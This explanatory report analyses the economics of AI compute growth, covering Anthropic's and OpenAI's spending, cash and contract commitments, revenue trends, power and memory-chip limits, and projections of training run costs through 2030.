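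Even the richest companies are close to having to borrow. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It also proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*). OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Information reports that it is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and $40 billion more in 2027.

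### Will revenue keep up?

Lenders and shareholders are betting on future revenue, and so far revenue has grown about as fast as spending. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from a yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

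Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% in the second. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold a year, enough to support fourfold growth in spending. But the ratio of revenue to computing costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72, mainly because of the expensive short-term contracts. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

You and Bye offer two possible explanations for the boom. Coding agents may have become useful enough in late 2025 to attract many new customers, as ChatGPT did in 2022, in which case growth will fade once most potential customers have them. Or each improvement in the models may open up a new market, and growth will continue for as long as the models improve. They also note that if the two companies' revenue kept tripling, it would match today's world economy in about six years. Growth must therefore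 slow within that time unless AI transforms the economy.

Anthropic's existing contracts limit how far it can cut spending. Its purchase commitments and leases total $895.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and some contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. About $213.8 billion of the total is less firm, because Anthropic can end those arrangements or because certain conditions must be met first. The payments run until 2045, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Kanchwala wrongly reported the amount due in that year as $518 billion.

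That amount gives a rough forecast of Anthropic's spending, though payments and accounting expenses don't match exactly. Anthropic's compute expense was about $21.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, and the payments already due would be 3.2 times as much. If the expense grew fourfold in each of the next two years, it would reach $87 billion and then $348 billion, which together would use up nearly all of the $447.5 billion that Anthropic has committed through 2030. Unless Anthropic signs many more contracts, its current ones fit one more year of very fast growth followed by a much slower rise.

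### Power and memory chips

OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If its capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach 154 gigawatts at the end of 2029, about the same as McKinsey's projection for all data centre demand in 2030. OpenAI's internal forecast is for slower growth, to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts would require capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year.

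There is little sign yet that power supply has stopped the largest data centres from growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

Memory has been a tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Manufacturers join the memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging, not the processors themselves, held back AI chip production in 2025. Memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, according to a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. A memory shortage would slow every developer, including those that design their own processors.

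Supply can still jump when a new chip arrives. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That equals a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

### How long can fourfold growth last?

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. While they hold a small share, they can grow faster than the world's supply by taking capacity that would have gone to others. Their share then changes like this:

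share after t years = starting share × (companies' growth ÷ world growth)^t

Epoch AI gives an example in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple what they have each year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches roughly 80% in five.

Supply may grow more slowly than that. It tripled in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that continues, total supply will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. The table applies the formula to three rates of world growth, starting from 20% at the end of 2025.

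| World growth per year | The two companies reach half | They reach all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| 2.5× | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 2× | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |

Starting from 15% would delay these dates by a year in the first row and by five to seven months in the others. The last column is only a mathematical limit, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power and need much of it themselves. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The middle column is therefore closer to the practical limit, so fourfold growth is hard to sustain much beyond 2028.

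After that, the two companies could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry did the same. With chips improving 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, capital spending on AI would have to grow about threefold a year. Epoch AI suggests this spending could reach perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. At that growth rate, it would reach $20 trillion or more in 2030, about a fifth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

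The largest training runs could keep growing even after companies' total computing stops growing. If a run uses 4% of a developer's yearly computing budget, the developer could make the next one five times larger by giving it 20%, without buying more chips. That computing would have to come from experiments or customers, so the developer could make such an increase only about once.

### Forecasts to 2030

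OpenAI has raised its forecast several times. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. In July that total reportedly rose to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), and Stan found a figure of $856 billion in a presentation from the same month (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

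*伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that analysts at the brokerage Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts to estimate its spending on computing infrastructure through 2030 at $614 billion. They expect yearly spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031. Their estimate assumes that every contract runs to plan, so delays and cancellations would lower it, while new contracts would raise it. OpenAI's $856 billion figure presumably includes computing it has not yet contracted for. That figure also depends on revenue growing about tenfold by 2030, according to *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026).

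Even the highest of these totals implies a sharp slowdown in spending growth. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and a total of $856 billion from 2026 through 2030, its spending will grow about 1.65-fold a year on average, reaching roughly $370 billion in 2030. If spending kept tripling each year, the five-year total would be about $6 trillion.

There are no comparable company forecasts for single training runs. The next table starts from Grok 4's training cost of $490 million in July 2025 and projects costs to the end of 2030 at three growth rates.

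| Yearly growth in cost | Where the rate comes from | Most expensive run at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65× | OpenAI's projected total spending | $8 billion |
| 2.4× | Cottier and colleagues' trend | $60 billion |
| 3.5× | Epoch AI's newer trend | $480 billion |

The last figure is more than OpenAI expects to spend on all its computing in 2030, so if that projection is even roughly right, the faster trend can't continue until then. A $60 billion run would take about a sixth of OpenAI's 2030 budget. That is possible, but it is a much larger share than Astra's. The figures in the first row are probably too low, since the largest runs of 2026 may already have cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

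Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined physical limits on scaling and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's compute, would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. Developers would reach that scale in spring 2029 if compute grew fivefold a year, or in early 2032 if it grew 2.5-fold a year. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP, such a run would cost about $330 billion. Five years of chip improvements at 30% to 49% a year would cut that to $45 billion to $90 billion.

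That Epoch AI forecast assumed developers would be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments now meet that condition, provided their revenue grows enough to pay for them. If it doesn't, training compute will still grow, but more slowly. As Epoch AI points out, spending the same amount on chips each year still adds to the total stock of chips for years, and each year's chips are better than the last.
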